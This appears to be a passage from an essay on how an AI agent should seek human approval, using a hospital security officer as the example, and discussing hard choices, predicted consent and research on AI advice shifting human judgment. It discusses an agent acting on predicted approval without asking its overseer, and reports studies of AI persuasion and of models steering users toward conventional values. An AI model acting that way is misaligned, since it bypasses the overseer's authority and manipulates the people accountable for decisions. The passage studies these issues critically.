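An objector could respond to all these errors by suggesting that the agent predict what the officer would choose if she were rested, had read everything and had no biases, instead of what she will click. Philosophers call these idealized preferences. Peter Railton proposed that what is good for a person is what a fully informed and rational version of her would want her actual self to want. Irving and Askell similarly hope that AI debate would find the answers people would give with unlimited knowledge and time.

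Idealizing the officer deals with the 3 a.m. click, but it gives up the objection's main advantage, that she could check the prediction. Nobody can observe what she would choose with unlimited knowledge. Somebody also has to decide which changes count as improvements. Few people would dispute that sleep and correct arithmetic do. It is less clear whether the ideal officer has sat with a patient whose scan came late, or met one whose employer found out about his illness. Either experience might change her weight, and the second might undo the effect of the first. The philosopher Connie Rosati has argued against views like Railton's partly on the ground that no single person could take in all the experiences such an adviser would need, because some of them change how a person sees the rest.

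A more modest claim, that the agent can predict what the officer chooses when she is careful, is easier to defend because the hospital can test it. On a few nights chosen at random, she could take two hours with the full file, talk to the clinics and decide without seeing the agent's prediction. The hospital would then compare her decision with the prediction. Forty such nights without a mismatch would still be compatible with an error rate of about 7%, at the usual 95% confidence level, and would show nothing about kinds of decision that didn't come up. But the hospital would learn something about the agent's predictions that it can't learn from her ordinary approvals.

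### Is a correct prediction as good as a choice?

Suppose the agent is always right about what the officer would choose on reflection. On many nights, the patients would then fare the same whether she or the agent chose. A consequentialist, who judges actions only by their results, might say that the agent should not phone her.

Medicine distinguishes predicting a patient's consent from obtaining it. A surgeon who knows that a conscious patient will agree to an operation must still ask her, and his prediction is no defence if he operates without asking. Her agreement tells him what she wants, but it also gives him permission, which she can grant or withhold for any reason, including one that nobody predicted.

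The hospital's case is weaker than the patient's. The officer is deciding about other people's records and appointments, so she has no personal right to have her weights prevail. Her authority comes from her office, and the board can hold her responsible for the plans she chooses. If the agent acts on its prediction and the patients complain, she can truthfully say that she didn't make the decision, and the agent can't be held responsible in her place.

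The hospital could fix this by delegating. The officer, or better the board, could instruct the agent to predict whether she would patch or wait and to act accordingly, up to a stated number of delays, and to call her when the case is unusual or the units disagree. That may be sensible for a hospital with hundreds of patches a year. The agent's permission to act would come from the instruction and end with it. Whoever issued the instruction would be deciding for many nights at once, much as the people who set λ decided for every liver.

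An agent working under such an instruction can still act too early. Suppose it predicts at six o'clock that the officer will approve a patch at ten. It may be right about what she thinks at six, but the head of the chemotherapy ward might ring her at nine, and she might change her mind. If the agent starts the patch at six, she loses the four hours in which she could have reconsidered.

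## What if the overseer's own values leave the choice open?

An agent that predicts the officer's choice and an agent that phones to ask her both assume that her values determine how to weigh delays against exposures, but her values may leave this open. She could read the whole request, trust every figure, think for an hour, and still find that her values don't settle whether 200 delayed appointments are worse than 2,500 expected exposures.

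The usual example of such a choice comes from the French philosopher Jean-Paul Sartre. During the Second World War, one of his students had to decide whether to join the Free French and fight the Nazis or stay with his mother, who had already lost one son. Wang points out that even if the student had known how much he would contribute to the fighting and how miserable his mother would be without him, he would still have had to decide how much weight to give each.

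### The small-improvement test

If neither option is better, it seems to follow that they are equally good and the student may as well toss a coin. Philosophers test this by improving one option slightly. Suppose he learns that the Free French are short of people with his skills, so he would be a little more useful than he thought. If the options had been exactly equal, this would settle the matter, as one gram tips a balanced scale. But he would probably be as torn as before. The general argument is:

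1. Neither A nor B is better.
2. A+ is slightly better than A.
3. A+ is still not better than B.
4. If A and B were equally good, anything better than A would also be better than B, which contradicts step 3.
5. So A and B aren't equally good, although neither is better.

Wang calls such options incommensurable. They violate completeness, the standard axiom of decision theory that, for any two options, either one is better or they are equal.

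The officer can apply the test to her own values. If her weight were exactly 12.5 exposures per delay, the plans would tie, and one fewer delay would lead her to patch tonight. Suppose instead that she thinks any weight from 8 to 20 is defensible. Ten fewer delays would move the break-even weight from 12.5 to about 13.2, which is still inside her range, so her values still wouldn't settle the choice. They do settle other cases. She would patch if the patch delayed fewer than 125 people, and wait if it delayed more than 312.

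### Ignorance, vagueness or parity

The test is meant to show that her hesitation isn't a tie, but philosophers disagree about what it is. The philosopher Ruth Chang, in *Hard Choices* (2017), compares several explanations:

| Explanation | What it means for the two plans |
|---|---|
| Ignorance | One plan is better, or they are equal, but the officer can't tell which |
| Incomparability | No comparison holds between the plans at all |
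| Vagueness | "Better" has blurred edges, as "tall" does, and this case falls in the blur |
| Parity | The plans are comparable, but neither is better and they aren't equal |

Chang defends the last one. She argues against ignorance with the example of someone who tastes a lemon sorbet and a slice of apple pie and finds that neither tastes better to her. Whipped cream improves the pie, but it still doesn't taste better than the sorbet. The taster isn't missing any information, because she is the authority on what tastes good to her. Chang argues against incomparability by noting that people sometimes face a hard choice and rationally conclude that they have most reason to take one option, which they couldn't do if the options had no relation to each other.

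Chang sets vagueness aside more quickly. If it were indeterminate which plan is better, the officer could choose any precise meaning of "better" she liked and decide on that basis. Chang thinks this misses what is hard about the choice. Her argument won't persuade someone who thinks the officer may do exactly that. The British philosopher John Broome, among others, holds that such cases are a kind of vagueness.

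Chang explains parity through the difference between two options. When one is better, the difference has a size and favours the better one. When they are equal, its size is zero. When they are on a par, the difference has a size but favours neither. Options are typically on a par when they are very different in kind but similarly good overall, like an original but badly developed essay and a solid but unoriginal one that both earn a B. A thimbleful of sorbet isn't on a par with a large slice of pie, because the pie is clearly better.

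Her vocabulary differs from Wang's. She calls values incommensurable when no common unit measures them, but that alone doesn't have to make a choice between them hard. For example, no unit measures both a lifetime's achievement and a slice of pie, but the achievement clearly adds more to a life.

### Making a reason by committing

If the options are on a par, the officer's reasons don't settle the choice, but Chang thinks a person can then create a new reason. Someone choosing between law and philosophy can commit to the financial security of a legal career, and that security then gives her a new reason to choose law. Another person could commit to the excitement of philosophy and be just as rational. Chang allows this only where the other reasons leave the matter open, so a commitment can't justify murder. Unlike a promise, a commitment doesn't need anyone else's acceptance, and the person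 who made it can drop it a moment later.

People don't always use this power. Some drift into whichever option is easiest or would please their parents, though Chang still counts drifting as a rational response.

Chang applies this to AI in *Human in the Loop!*, where she proposes that designers build machines that recognize hard choices, stop there, and wait for a person. She doesn't want to ban machines from making decisions for people, partly because algorithms already decide who gets a mortgage. In her view, a machine may toss a coin when it faces ignorance, incomparability or vagueness, but not when it faces parity. This fits awkwardly with her tolerance for drifting. The drifter does choose intentionally, but if someone may become a lawyer because it is the path of least resistance, it isn't obvious why tossing a coin would be worse.

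Researchers at Oxford are trying to build such a system. According to Oxford Faculty of Law's *The Parity Model*, one application is recruitment, where the software would alert the hiring committee to a hard choice between candidates. The committee would say which values matter most for the job, and its answer would change the algorithm as well as the outcome. The project lasts one year and uses simplified models, so it can't show much about real hiring.

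### Why optimizers miss hard choices

Software that scores each plan with a weighted sum cannot represent parity, because one plan's total must be larger than, smaller than or equal to the other's. If the totals are equal, one fewer delay in either plan breaks the tie, so a weighted sum cannot reproduce the officer's judgments in the small-improvement test.

Listing the undominated options, as the liver researchers did, doesn't identify a hard choice either, because the list can also include options that tie or are easy to choose between. A model's uncertainty doesn't reliably identify one, because a system that gives each plan a 50% chance of being the right choice may just lack information.

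Goodman (2021), in *Hard Choices and Hard Limits for Artificial Intelligence*, draws a stronger conclusion from Chang's theory. He thinks some choices are beyond AI in principle, because machine learning needs a single number to optimize and human values can't always be reduced to one. His example is an algorithm that recommends job candidates and must be fair to men and women. Researchers have proposed more than twenty definitions of fairness, and Kleinberg and colleagues proved that three common fairness conditions can't, in general, all hold at once. Goodman concludes that some definitions are on a par, that only people can commit to one, and that handing this decision to AI would be "unconscionable".

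The proof shows that choosing one definition means giving up something another offers. Many easy choices also involve giving something up, so the proof doesn't show that the definitions are on a par. An employer might have good reasons to think that one definition suits a particular job better. Goodman also accepts that an AI system can apply a definition once people have committed to it, so his limit concerns who sets the rule.

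### Wang's two problems

Wang argues that AI agents, unlike people, can't tell when options are incommensurable rather than equal or clearly ranked (the Identification Problem), and can't resolve a hard choice once they have found one (the Resolution Problem).

He expects the first to cause trouble for alignment, the effort to make AI systems act on human intentions and values. Designers who want an agent to serve several values may find that no precise set of weights is correct, even if ethicists agree about everything else. People may also distrust an agent that never finds a choice hard, as they would distrust a student who abandoned his mother without hesitating. The most practical worry is that an agent that infers weights from past choices may infer weights that never existed. Someone who went to Lisbon instead of Barcelona may have preferred it, picked it arbitrarily, or come to prefer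 it while deciding, and her travel record would be the same in all three cases.

A language model can often say that a choice is hard and explain why. Wang replies that the model is predicting what people would say, not weighing objectives itself. That may not matter to the officer, who only needs the model to flag such choices correctly. Wang accepts that models could in theory learn to do this but doubts it is feasible, because records of people's choices rarely show whether they found the options incommensurable, were unsure, or were indifferent.

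In *Who Gets the Kidney?*, Dickerson, Hosseini and colleagues (2025) asked people and nine language models which of two patients should receive a kidney, with the option of flipping a coin. People often chose the coin and the models rarely did, even when the researchers reworded the option as, for example, "Both patients deserve the kidney". The researchers then trained four smaller models on 3,960 decisions by 132 people. After training, the models flipped coins, but more than 60% of their flips came where the person had chosen a patient, and they missed more than 75% of the cases where the person had flipped.

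The study doesn't measure parity directly. People may flip a coin because the patients seem equal, because a lottery seems fair, or because they don't want to choose who goes without. The study's models also date from 2024 and 2025, but more recent evidence points the same way. *The Constitutional Coverage Trilemma in AI Governance* reports that where frontier models agreed with the human majority on a conflict between values, 52–74% of people chose the majority option, compared with 87–99% of the models' answers. The comparison is a little unfair, since one model answering many times should be more consistent than a crowd. But an officer who sees only the model's answer won't learn that people were divided, sometimes nearly evenly.

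Wang thinks that resolving a hard choice means coming to prefer one option by deliberating, which can involve changing one's own goals, so picking at random doesn't resolve it. He knows of no technology that lets an AI agent revise its goals as people do, since even systems that modify themselves follow procedures that people designed. He also isn't sure that anyone should build such an agent, because it might change its goals in ways that its users would hate.

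Wang criticizes Chang and Goodman for several reasons:

- They don't engage closely with particular technologies, especially large language models.
- They don't explain why AI has to recognize hard choices when nobody asked this of older software.
- They define hard choices by the reasons a person responds to, but AI systems don't respond to reasons.
- They offer no constructive proposal.

The second criticism is the most serious, although Wang partly answers it himself by noting that AI systems are more general and less closely supervised than older programs. The third matters less if the machine only has to detect the choice and pass it to a person, because the reasons for choosing are then that person's. The Oxford project is at least an attempt to meet the fourth.

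### When nobody can wait for a person

Wang doubts that an AI can always hand the choice to a human. A self-driving car may face many hard choices on one journey, and returning each one to the driver would defeat the purpose of the car and could be dangerous. He makes similar points about automated trading, healthcare and military systems. Tech Policy Press' *Should we leave it to AI to make our hard choices* argues that the decision to delegate should depend on the structure of the choice and the values involved, whatever the stakes. Wang's examples suggest that it should also depend on the time available. In the hospital case there are hours to decide, which is enough time to ask the officer.

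For finding hard choices, Wang suggests an ensemble of several scoring models, each with slightly different weights, all within the range that a reasonable person could accept. If every model favours the same plan, the agent has a clear answer. If they disagree, it treats the choice as hard. Here is how five models with weights of 8, 11, 14, 17 and 20 would judge the hospital's plans:

| Situation | Break-even weight | Models that would patch | Result |
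|---|---|---|---|
| 200 delays, as in the request | 12.5 | 2 of 5 | Hard choice |
| 190 delays | 13.2 | 2 of 5 | Hard choice |
| 80 delays | 31.25 | 5 of 5 | Patch |
| 200 delays, 1% chance of a breach if it waits | 2.5 | 0 of 5 | Wait |

In the second row, the ensemble passes the small-improvement test. Wang presents the ensemble as a concept and hasn't built one. Somebody would have to choose its range, and an ensemble that started at 13 instead of 8 would wait on the original figures without flagging the choice as hard. The cutoffs also seem too sharp, since this ensemble treats 126 delays as a hard choice and 124 as an easy one.

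It can also give the same result for a different reason. The five weights might be guesses about the one weight the officer really has, and they would disagree in the same way. The agent should then ask her for a fact, whereas if all five are acceptable to her, it should ask her to make a decision.

### Perhaps one plan is better after all

Epistemicists think that ignorance explains every hard choice. Wang disagrees and calls this a minority position, but it does explain why small improvements to one option often don't settle the choice. Suppose the correct weight is 14, but the officer can tell only that it lies between 8 and 20. Waiting is then better at 200 delays and at 190, and patching is better at 170, but she is equally unsure in all three cases. An epistemicist would reject the first step of the argument, because her inability to see which plan is better doesn't show that neither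 is.

Chang's dessert example is a good reply when the chooser is judging her own pleasure. It is less convincing for the hospital, because the officer isn't the authority on how bad a delay is for somebody else. Chang answers that people can be practically certain that neither option is better without knowing it beyond doubt. But she concedes that higher stakes require more confidence, so a decision about the records of 100,000 patients is a hard case for Chang's view. If epistemicists are right, there is a correct weight that the officer can't check, which is the same problem she faces under moral realism.

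### Tossing a coin

If her values don't favour either plan, the agent could also pick at random. Wang considers this fine for choosing between Lisbon and Barcelona, while Chang objects even there. Picking at random takes little time or effort, and it may be fairer than letting whoever is on duty decide. Many people in the kidney study evidently thought it acceptable for life-and-death decisions.

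Picking at random more than once can leave the agent with a worse plan than one it turned down. Suppose the agent has lined up a patch that would delay 190 people, tosses a coin, and switches to waiting. An hour later, the only free slot for the patch would delay 200 people. The agent tosses again and patches. The officer's values left each choice open, but the patch delays ten more people than the first plan would have, for no benefit. The agent can avoid this by tossing only once or by remembering which plans it has turned down.

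The bigger drawback is weaker accountability. Wang notes that randomizing partly releases the chooser from responsibility for the result. Danaher, in *Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps*, argues that such gaps in responsibility are sometimes welcome, and that one advantage of autonomous machines is letting people embrace them. Sartre's student might have welcomed such a gap, but a patient who wants to know why somebody's records came before her scan has less reason to. The hospital requires approval largely so that someone can answer her.

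### Is commitment special to humans?

The blogger Stephen Downes, replying to Chang, says that deep learning systems already weigh many complex possibilities, as humans do. That doesn't settle the matter, because a system can weigh many possibilities and still reduce them to a single score. But an agent could go beyond scoring by writing "privacy comes first this year" into its stored instructions and following that rule from then on. This would bind the agent more firmly than Chang's commitments bind people, who can drop theirs at any time.

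Chang would probably say that the agent hasn't put its will behind anything. Wang would add that its rules for changing rules came from human designers. Both may be right, but the officer's priorities also came from her training and her employer, and people often don't commit at all. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) describes research in which people narrow down the options, then choose by some secondary criterion, often with some randomness. If the officer picks Plan A because it comes first on the screen, a machine could do the same. The hospital has given her the authority to choose, and she must answer for the choice, which is a stronger reason to leave it to her than a special power of the human will.

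### Approval without an answer in advance

If the overseer's values leave a choice open, a forecast of what she will approve can't be right or wrong until she decides. The agent might still estimate that she approves such plans 60% of the time, but acting on that estimate would make the choice for her. This limits the earlier proposal to let an agent act on predicted approvals, which works best where her values settle the matter.

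A screen with only "approve" and "reject" also hides the difference. *Internal Pluralism and the Limits of Pairwise Comparisons* (2026) questions the practice of learning a person's values from forced choices between two options, because her values may conflict so deeply that she can't give an answer with moral authority. A third button could be labeled "My priorities don't settle this." If she pressed it, the agent could look for a plan that avoids the conflict, such as Plan C, or pass the decision to somebody with more authority.

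If no such plan turns up, nobody can fault the officer for choosing the wrong plan, but people can still fault her for not reading the request, favouring her own department, or accepting the agent's recommendation by default.

Committing is also more complicated here than in Chang's examples, which mostly concern a person's own life. An officer's commitment to privacy gives a chemotherapy patient no reason to accept a delay. *Hard Choices in Artificial Intelligence* (2021) reinterprets parity for groups of people with different interests and unequal power, which makes settling a hard choice a political matter. On that view, the hospital's board should make the commitment after hearing from patients and staff, and publish it. For example, the board could count a delay as 15 exposures until the next review, in which case the officer would wait tonight. The board would have to give up the freedom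 to change its priority at any moment, because patients couldn't rely on it otherwise.

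## Do AI predictions change how people weigh outcomes?

Until the board publishes a weight, the security officer has to choose one herself. If anything from 8 to 20 exposures per delay seems defensible to her, a small influence, possibly the agent's own request, can determine which weight she chooses. Reading "3% chance of a breach" might make her care more about breaches and less about delays, although Simon's division between experts who supply facts and officials who supply values assumes that learning the facts doesn't change the values. If so, even an agent that reported only accurate forecasts would influence the trade-off that the hospital reserved for her.

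### A new estimate or a new weight

Suppose an officer means to wait for the weekend, reads the agent's forecast, and patches tonight instead. Either of these changes could explain it:

| What changed | Before the forecast | After the forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Her estimate | She thinks waiting carries a 1% risk and counts a delay as 5 exposures | She thinks it carries a 3% risk and still counts a delay as 5 |
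| Her weight | She thinks waiting carries a 3% risk and counts a delay as 20 exposures | She still thinks it carries a 3% risk but counts a delay as 10 |

In the top row, the forecast informed her, as it was meant to. In the bottom row, it changed how she weighed the outcomes without giving her any new information. Someone who saw only which button she pressed could not tell the two cases apart.

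Green and Chen (2021), in *Algorithmic Risk Assessments Can Alter Human Decision-Making Processes in High-Stakes Government Contexts*, designed an experiment to separate the two. They studied risk assessments, which are statistical estimates of how likely a person is to cause some bad outcome. Some American judges see such an estimate before deciding whether to jail a defendant until trial. Green and Chen analysed responses from 2,140 online participants, who acted either as judges making that decision or as officials granting home improvement loans. Half saw an algorithm's risk estimate for each person, given as a percentage without a recommendation.

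Within each half, about three quarters of the participants made decisions and the rest only estimated risks. Green and Chen separated these tasks because estimating a risk might make people pay more attention to it. They used the estimators' average to approximate what the deciders believed. Then they compared how often deciders refused people at the same level of believed risk, with and without the algorithm.

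| | Pretrial release | Loans |
|---|---|---|
| Average believed risk without the algorithm | 40.6% | 38.5% |
| Average believed risk with it | 38.9% | 24.3% |
| Share jailed or refused without it | 44.5% | 22.1% |
| Share jailed or refused with it | 42.1% | 23.1% |

The loans are the clearer case. The algorithm made people's risk estimates more accurate and much lower, yet they refused about as many applicants as before (the small rise could be chance). When people believed an applicant's risk was 30%, the chance of refusal was 8.7% without the algorithm and 18.8% with it. In simulations, the refusal rate fell to 14.9% if the algorithm changed only the estimates, but was 23.2% if it also changed how people weighed outcomes.

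In the pretrial setting, participants who saw the algorithm became more sensitive to differences in risk, jailing fewer defendants they believed were low-risk and more they believed were high-risk. Because Black defendants had higher risk estimates on average, this shift made the gap between Black and white detention rates 1.9 percentage points wider than better estimates alone would have. Participants apparently didn't notice these effects, since those who had seen the algorithm's figures expressed less support for basing decisions on risk than those who hadn't.

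The participants were laypeople with nothing at stake, and the researchers never measured what the people making the decisions believed. Green and Chen argue that their data rule out one rival explanation, that the algorithm merely made people more confident in their estimates, but others remain. Without an algorithm, people's private estimates for the same defendant probably vary a lot, which weakens the link between the group's average estimate and any one person's decision. An algorithm that brought the estimates closer together would strengthen that link even if people weighed outcomes as before, and this could account for some of the pretrial result. The loans result is harder to explain that way, but perhaps participants refused the riskiest fifth or so of the applicants they saw, whatever the percentages were. In that case, their weights didn't change either, and the level of the forecast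 hardly mattered to them. On any of these readings, better forecasts didn't lead to the decisions they supported.

The effect also took a different form in each setting, and Green and Chen don't know why, so we can't predict from their experiment what a hospital officer would do. But it does suggest looking out for requests that quantify only one side of a trade-off. The algorithm gave a number for the risk but none for the harm of jailing someone or refusing a loan. A request that gave a precise chance of a breach but mentioned only "some disruption to clinics" would have the same imbalance.

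### The same figures in different words

The wording of a forecast can also affect the officer's choice. Tversky and Kahneman (1981) showed in *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice* that preferences often reverse when only the description changes, which they considered a violation of a basic requirement of rational choice.

A year later McNeil's group returned to the choice between surgery and radiation for lung cancer. In *On the elicitation of preferences for alternative therapies* (1982), they asked 238 patients with other chronic illnesses, 491 graduate students and 424 doctors to imagine having the disease. These were the prospects:

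| Out of 100 people treated | Alive after treatment | Alive after one year | Alive after five years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Surgery | 90 | 68 | 34 |
| Radiation | 100 | 77 | 22 |

Some people read how many patients survived, and others read how many died. All three groups, including doctors, found surgery more attractive in the survival version. Overall, 75% chose surgery in the survival version and 58% in the mortality version (Macchi and Zulato, 2021, *Numbers do not add up!*).

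Macchi and Zulato suspected that people were misreading the numbers, rather than giving more weight to dying on the operating table because the wording mentioned death. In the mortality version, 10 of 100 surgical patients would die during treatment, 32 would have died by one year and 66 by five years. These are running totals, but a hurried reader may add them up and get 108 deaths among 100 patients. The same mistake gives 101 for radiation, so surgery looks deadlier, although it leaves more people alive after five years.

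They repeated the experiment with 150 students, and 81.3% chose surgery in the survival version against 20.0% in the mortality version. Students of medicine and statistics were as susceptible as the others, and several participants complained that the numbers didn't add up. In two further studies, with 180 and 430 people, the researchers also tested a version that gave the new deaths in each period (10, then 22, then 34), and the effect disappeared. Other researchers had earlier tried similar rewordings, with conflicting results.

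So one of the best-known framing effects may partly be a factual mistake that clearer figures can fix, though probably not entirely. The 1982 study also found that surgery gained support when people knew which treatment was which, and adding up deaths wrongly doesn't explain that. *Communicating treatment risks and benefits to cancer patients*, a review, describes a trial in which people who read only negatively worded outcomes liked a more effective but more toxic treatment less than people who read positive wording or both kinds.

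The agent can also choose how to present the hospital's figures. It can write that waiting is six times as likely to end in a breach, or that patching raises the chance of avoiding one from 97% to 99.5%. Both are correct. An officer who would patch after reading one and wait after reading the other hasn't settled how to weigh the outcomes, and she can find that out only if she sees both.

### Advice that takes a side

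Most approval requests also include an argument for something. To test whether an argument can change how a person weighs outcomes, researchers would ideally keep the facts fixed. The trolley problem does this, since everyone knows how many people will die in each version. In one version, a runaway trolley will kill five people unless someone diverts it to a track where it will kill one. In another, the only way to stop it is to push a large stranger off a bridge into its path.

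For *ChatGPT's inconsistent moral advice influences users' judgment*, Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl (2023) asked ChatGPT two weeks after its release whether it is right to sacrifice one person to save five. It sometimes argued for the sacrifice and sometimes against it. They then showed American participants one of these answers with one of two dilemmas. People who had read an argument for the sacrifice were more likely to approve of it in both dilemmas, and in the one that involved pushing someone off a bridge, the advice reversed the majority's judgment. Telling people that the advice came from a chatbot made almost no difference.

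Afterwards, 80% of participants said they would have made the same judgment without the advice. But the judgment they thought they would have made still depended on which advice they had read, so many had adopted the chatbot's position and believed it was already theirs. An officer who sincerely reports that the agent's recommendation didn't influence her may therefore be wrong.

The analysis covers only the 767 of 1,851 recruits who could correctly say afterwards who had advised them and what the advice was. The researchers had planned this restriction in advance, but people who remember advice may also be the ones it influenced, so the effect on all recruits was probably smaller. In a follow-up with 1,925 people, *Inconsistent advice by ChatGPT influences decision making in various areas* (Ikeda, 2024) found that ChatGPT's advice influenced decisions about as much as an expert's. Some decisions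 were harder to influence, particularly those based on negative emotions, and advice to take a smaller reward immediately had no effect.

Those chatbots are now several generations old. Current models are very persuasive, at least when told to persuade. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 people. In three of them, participants rated a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with an AI or a human trying to win support for it, and rated it again. The human persuaders competed for cash prizes, and the elite debaters among them chose the topics and had paid research time.

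| Human persuaders | How much further AI moved opinion (points out of 100) |
|---|---|
| Random online workers | 8.2 |
| Top performers in an online persuasion tournament | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 5.9 |
| Elite competitive debaters | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching with the AI | 4.1 |

Among people who initially opposed a proposal, 48% supported it after talking to the AI, compared with 24–34% after talking to the various groups of humans.

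The AI's advantage seems to come from volume. It wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly, while debaters wrote 54 words in about a minute and a half. When the researchers limited the AI to roughly human length and speed, it did no better than the coached debaters. The unrestricted AI made about 37 checkable claims per conversation and the restricted one about 12. Across the groups, the number of claims predicted persuasion very well, and the number of accurate claims predicted it less well. Participants could hardly tell which persuaders were making things up.

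The remaining experiment used real money. Canvassers from a firm that had raised funds for Save the Children for seven years competed with an AI to get participants to donate part of a £1 bonus. Compared with people who had an unrelated chat, participants gave about 7 pence more after talking to a canvasser and 21 pence more after talking to the AI.

The experiments don't separate changes in what people believed a policy would do from changes in how much weight they gave each outcome. The AI had instructions to supply information, so a participant who came to support a policy may have learned, or mislearned, what it would do. The distinction matters less to an overseer than it might seem, because a verdict that depends on the number of claims regardless of their accuracy is a poor guide to both the facts and the overseer's priorities. The effect on opinions fell from 12.9 points to 1.9 among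 people the researchers contacted again five to ten months later. That may be reassuring about elections, but an approved action can take effect before the influence fades.

An agent may also steer without anyone telling it to. *HumanAgencyBench* (Sturgeon, Samuelson and colleagues, 2025) tested 25 language models on simulated users who stated an unusual value, such as a fondness for palindromes, and faced a choice between it and an ordinary benefit like money. Models scored badly if they pushed the user towards the ordinary benefit instead of helping her act on the unusual value. Anthropic's models scored highest across the benchmark's six behaviours but lowest on this one. Because the users were simulated, the benchmark measures what models write, not how it affects the people who read it. Still, a hospital officer who gives punctuality unusually high weight might find her agent repeatedly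 arguing for the conventional weight.

### What it costs to overrule the agent

An officer may follow the agent's advice even when its arguments don't persuade her, because she will have to explain herself if she waits against that advice and a breach follows, but probably won't if she follows it and things go wrong.

McLaughlin and Spiess (2022), in *Algorithmic Assistance with Recommendation-Dependent Preferences*, put this into a formula using the example of a judge deciding on bail. Let *a* be the cost of jailing someone who would have caused no trouble, *b* the cost of releasing someone who commits a crime or misses the trial, and *d* an extra personal cost to the judge if such a release went against the algorithm's advice. When the algorithm recommends jail, she releases only if the risk is at most:

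*a* / (*a* + *b* + *d*)

Suppose *a* is 1 and *b* is 4. If *d* is 0, the threshold is 1/5, or 20%. If *d* is 5, it falls to 1/10, or 10%. A defendant whose risk she puts at 15%, after taking everything into account, goes free under the first threshold and to jail under the second. She believes the same thing about him both times, but in the second case she gives public safety more weight relative to his liberty because of her own exposure to blame, which *d* represents.

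The model is mathematical and isn't evidence of how real judges behave, but McLaughlin and Spiess cite field research by Albright (2023), who found that recommendations changed how judges weigh risks in bail decisions. To reduce this effect, they suggest that the algorithm sometimes give no recommendation, especially when it is unsure of the best decision. The hospital could also reduce *d* directly by reviewing a sample of the nights when the officer agreed with the agent as closely as the nights when she didn't. Green and Chen's participants never saw a recommendation, though, so removing it probably wouldn't remove every effect on how she weighs outcomes.

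### Overrides: mistakes or different aims?

*Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (2024) describes a randomized trial of a risk assessment for bail hearings in Dane County, Wisconsin, where the judge went against its recommendation in slightly more than 30% of cases. That figure is not an error rate, nor does it prove that the judge was exercising healthy independence.

Jon Kleinberg and colleagues studied bail decisions in New York City in *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (2018). They trained an algorithm to predict which defendants would cause trouble if released. They estimated that following its ranking could have cut crime by up to 24.7% without jailing more people, or cut the number in jail by up to 41.9% without more crime. These figures may overstate how badly judges predict, because judges may also care about things the algorithm doesn't predict. A judge with several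 aims can look incompetent when scored on only one of them, a distortion that Kleinberg and colleagues call omitted-payoff bias.

In a hypothetical case with two defendants, if the harm from a release that goes wrong counts as 100, releasing a defendant with a 40% risk has an expected harm of 40.

| | Defendant A | Defendant B |
|---|---|---|
| Risk according to the algorithm | 40% | 30% |
| Judge 1 accepts both risks, counts jail as a cost of 25, and adds 20 for A's young children | Releases (40 is less than 45) | Jails (30 is more than 25) |
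| Judge 2 wrongly thinks A's risk is 20%, counts jail as a cost of 25, and ignores the children | Releases (20 is less than 25) | Jails (30 is more than 25) |

Both judges release the riskier defendant, Judge 1 because their aim differs from that of the algorithm's designers, and Judge 2 by mistake. More cases may not help tell the judges apart. If Judge 2 always thinks parents of young children are harmless, the two may make identical decisions for years. Armstrong and Mindermann proved that this problem arises in general, and it also appears in ordinary court records.

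Kleinberg and colleagues checked some of the aims that judges might plausibly have, and found that the algorithm could also reduce violent crime and racial disparities in jailing, so it is unlikely that judges departed from its ranking for the sake of either. This kind of check can't rule out aims that leave no trace in the data, such as concern for a defendant's children, who may barely appear in a court's files.

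In *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans* (2024), Megan Stevenson and Jennifer Doleac found that judges sentencing felony defendants in Virginia had an aim besides preventing reoffending. After the state introduced risk scores, defendants with high scores got longer sentences and those with low scores got shorter ones, but there was no robust evidence that reoffending fell. One reason was that judges were systematically lenient with young defendants, despite their high risk of reoffending. That is a serious error when measured against the score, but courts have long treated youth as a reason for leniency because they consider young people less to blame. Stevenson and Doleac suggest that earlier research may have overestimated how often judges predict badly, since it could count choices like these as mistakes.

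De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2022) examined a tool that helps workers at a child-maltreatment hotline decide which calls to investigate. A glitch made the tool show some wrong scores, and workers were less likely to follow it when its score was wrong. The glitch didn't change the children's circumstances or the workers' values, so the most likely explanation is that workers were judging the facts for themselves. Some of their overrides therefore corrected the tool's errors, but we can't infer from the glitch why they made the others.

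A hospital that logs every departure from the agent's advice as an officer's error would train its officers to give up any aim the agent leaves out. Logging every departure as an expression of the officer's values would be just as careless, because she may have misread a table. It would be better for the officer to record, before she knows the outcome, whether she doubts the forecast or accepts it but cares about something else.

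### Weights that people make up when asked

In *The Construction of Preference* (1995), the American psychologist Paul Slovic argued that people often form their preferences when asked for them, and that the way they are asked affects the result. If so, the officer may not have had a weight beforehand for a forecast or an argument to change.

The best-known evidence is an experiment that he and Sarah Lichtenstein had published in 1971. People considered pairs of bets like this one:

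| | Chance of winning | Prize | Otherwise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe bet | 99% | $4 | Lose $1 |
| Long shot | 33% | $16 | Lose $2 |

The two bets have almost the same average payoff, $3.95 and $3.94. Many people chose the safe bet when asked which to play, but demanded a higher price to sell the long shot. People seem to focus on the dollar amounts when setting a price and on the chance of winning when choosing. In 1979, the economists David Grether and Charles Plott tried to show that this reversal would disappear with real money and careful procedures, but it persisted.

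The officer could easily do something similar. If asked how many exposed records are as bad as one delayed appointment, she might say 8, which means she should patch tonight. If asked to pick a plan, she might think of the 200 patients and wait, which implies a weight above 12.5. If Slovic is right, she may have no true weight behind these answers, though a statistician would probably treat them as two noisy measurements of one that lies somewhere in between. Amos Tversky and Richard Thaler compared Slovic's view to that of a baseball umpire who insists that a pitch is neither a ball nor a strike until he calls it.

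The thesis has limits, because people have firm preferences about familiar things. An officer who has cared for dying patients may have a settled view of what a late chemotherapy session means. Preferences can also become firmer with practice. In 1990 Yun-Peng Chu and Ruey-Ling Chu found that people largely stopped reversing their choices between bets after an experimenter had exploited the inconsistency a few times at their expense. Weighing exposed records against delayed appointments is much less familiar, and the officer gets no such feedback on it.

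This is a deeper problem than a shortage of data for designs that try to learn her weights. An agent that asks her a question, or shows her a forecast and watches what she does, may be helping to produce the weight it records. It also becomes harder to argue that the agent has distorted her real values, since she may not have had a settled value to distort.

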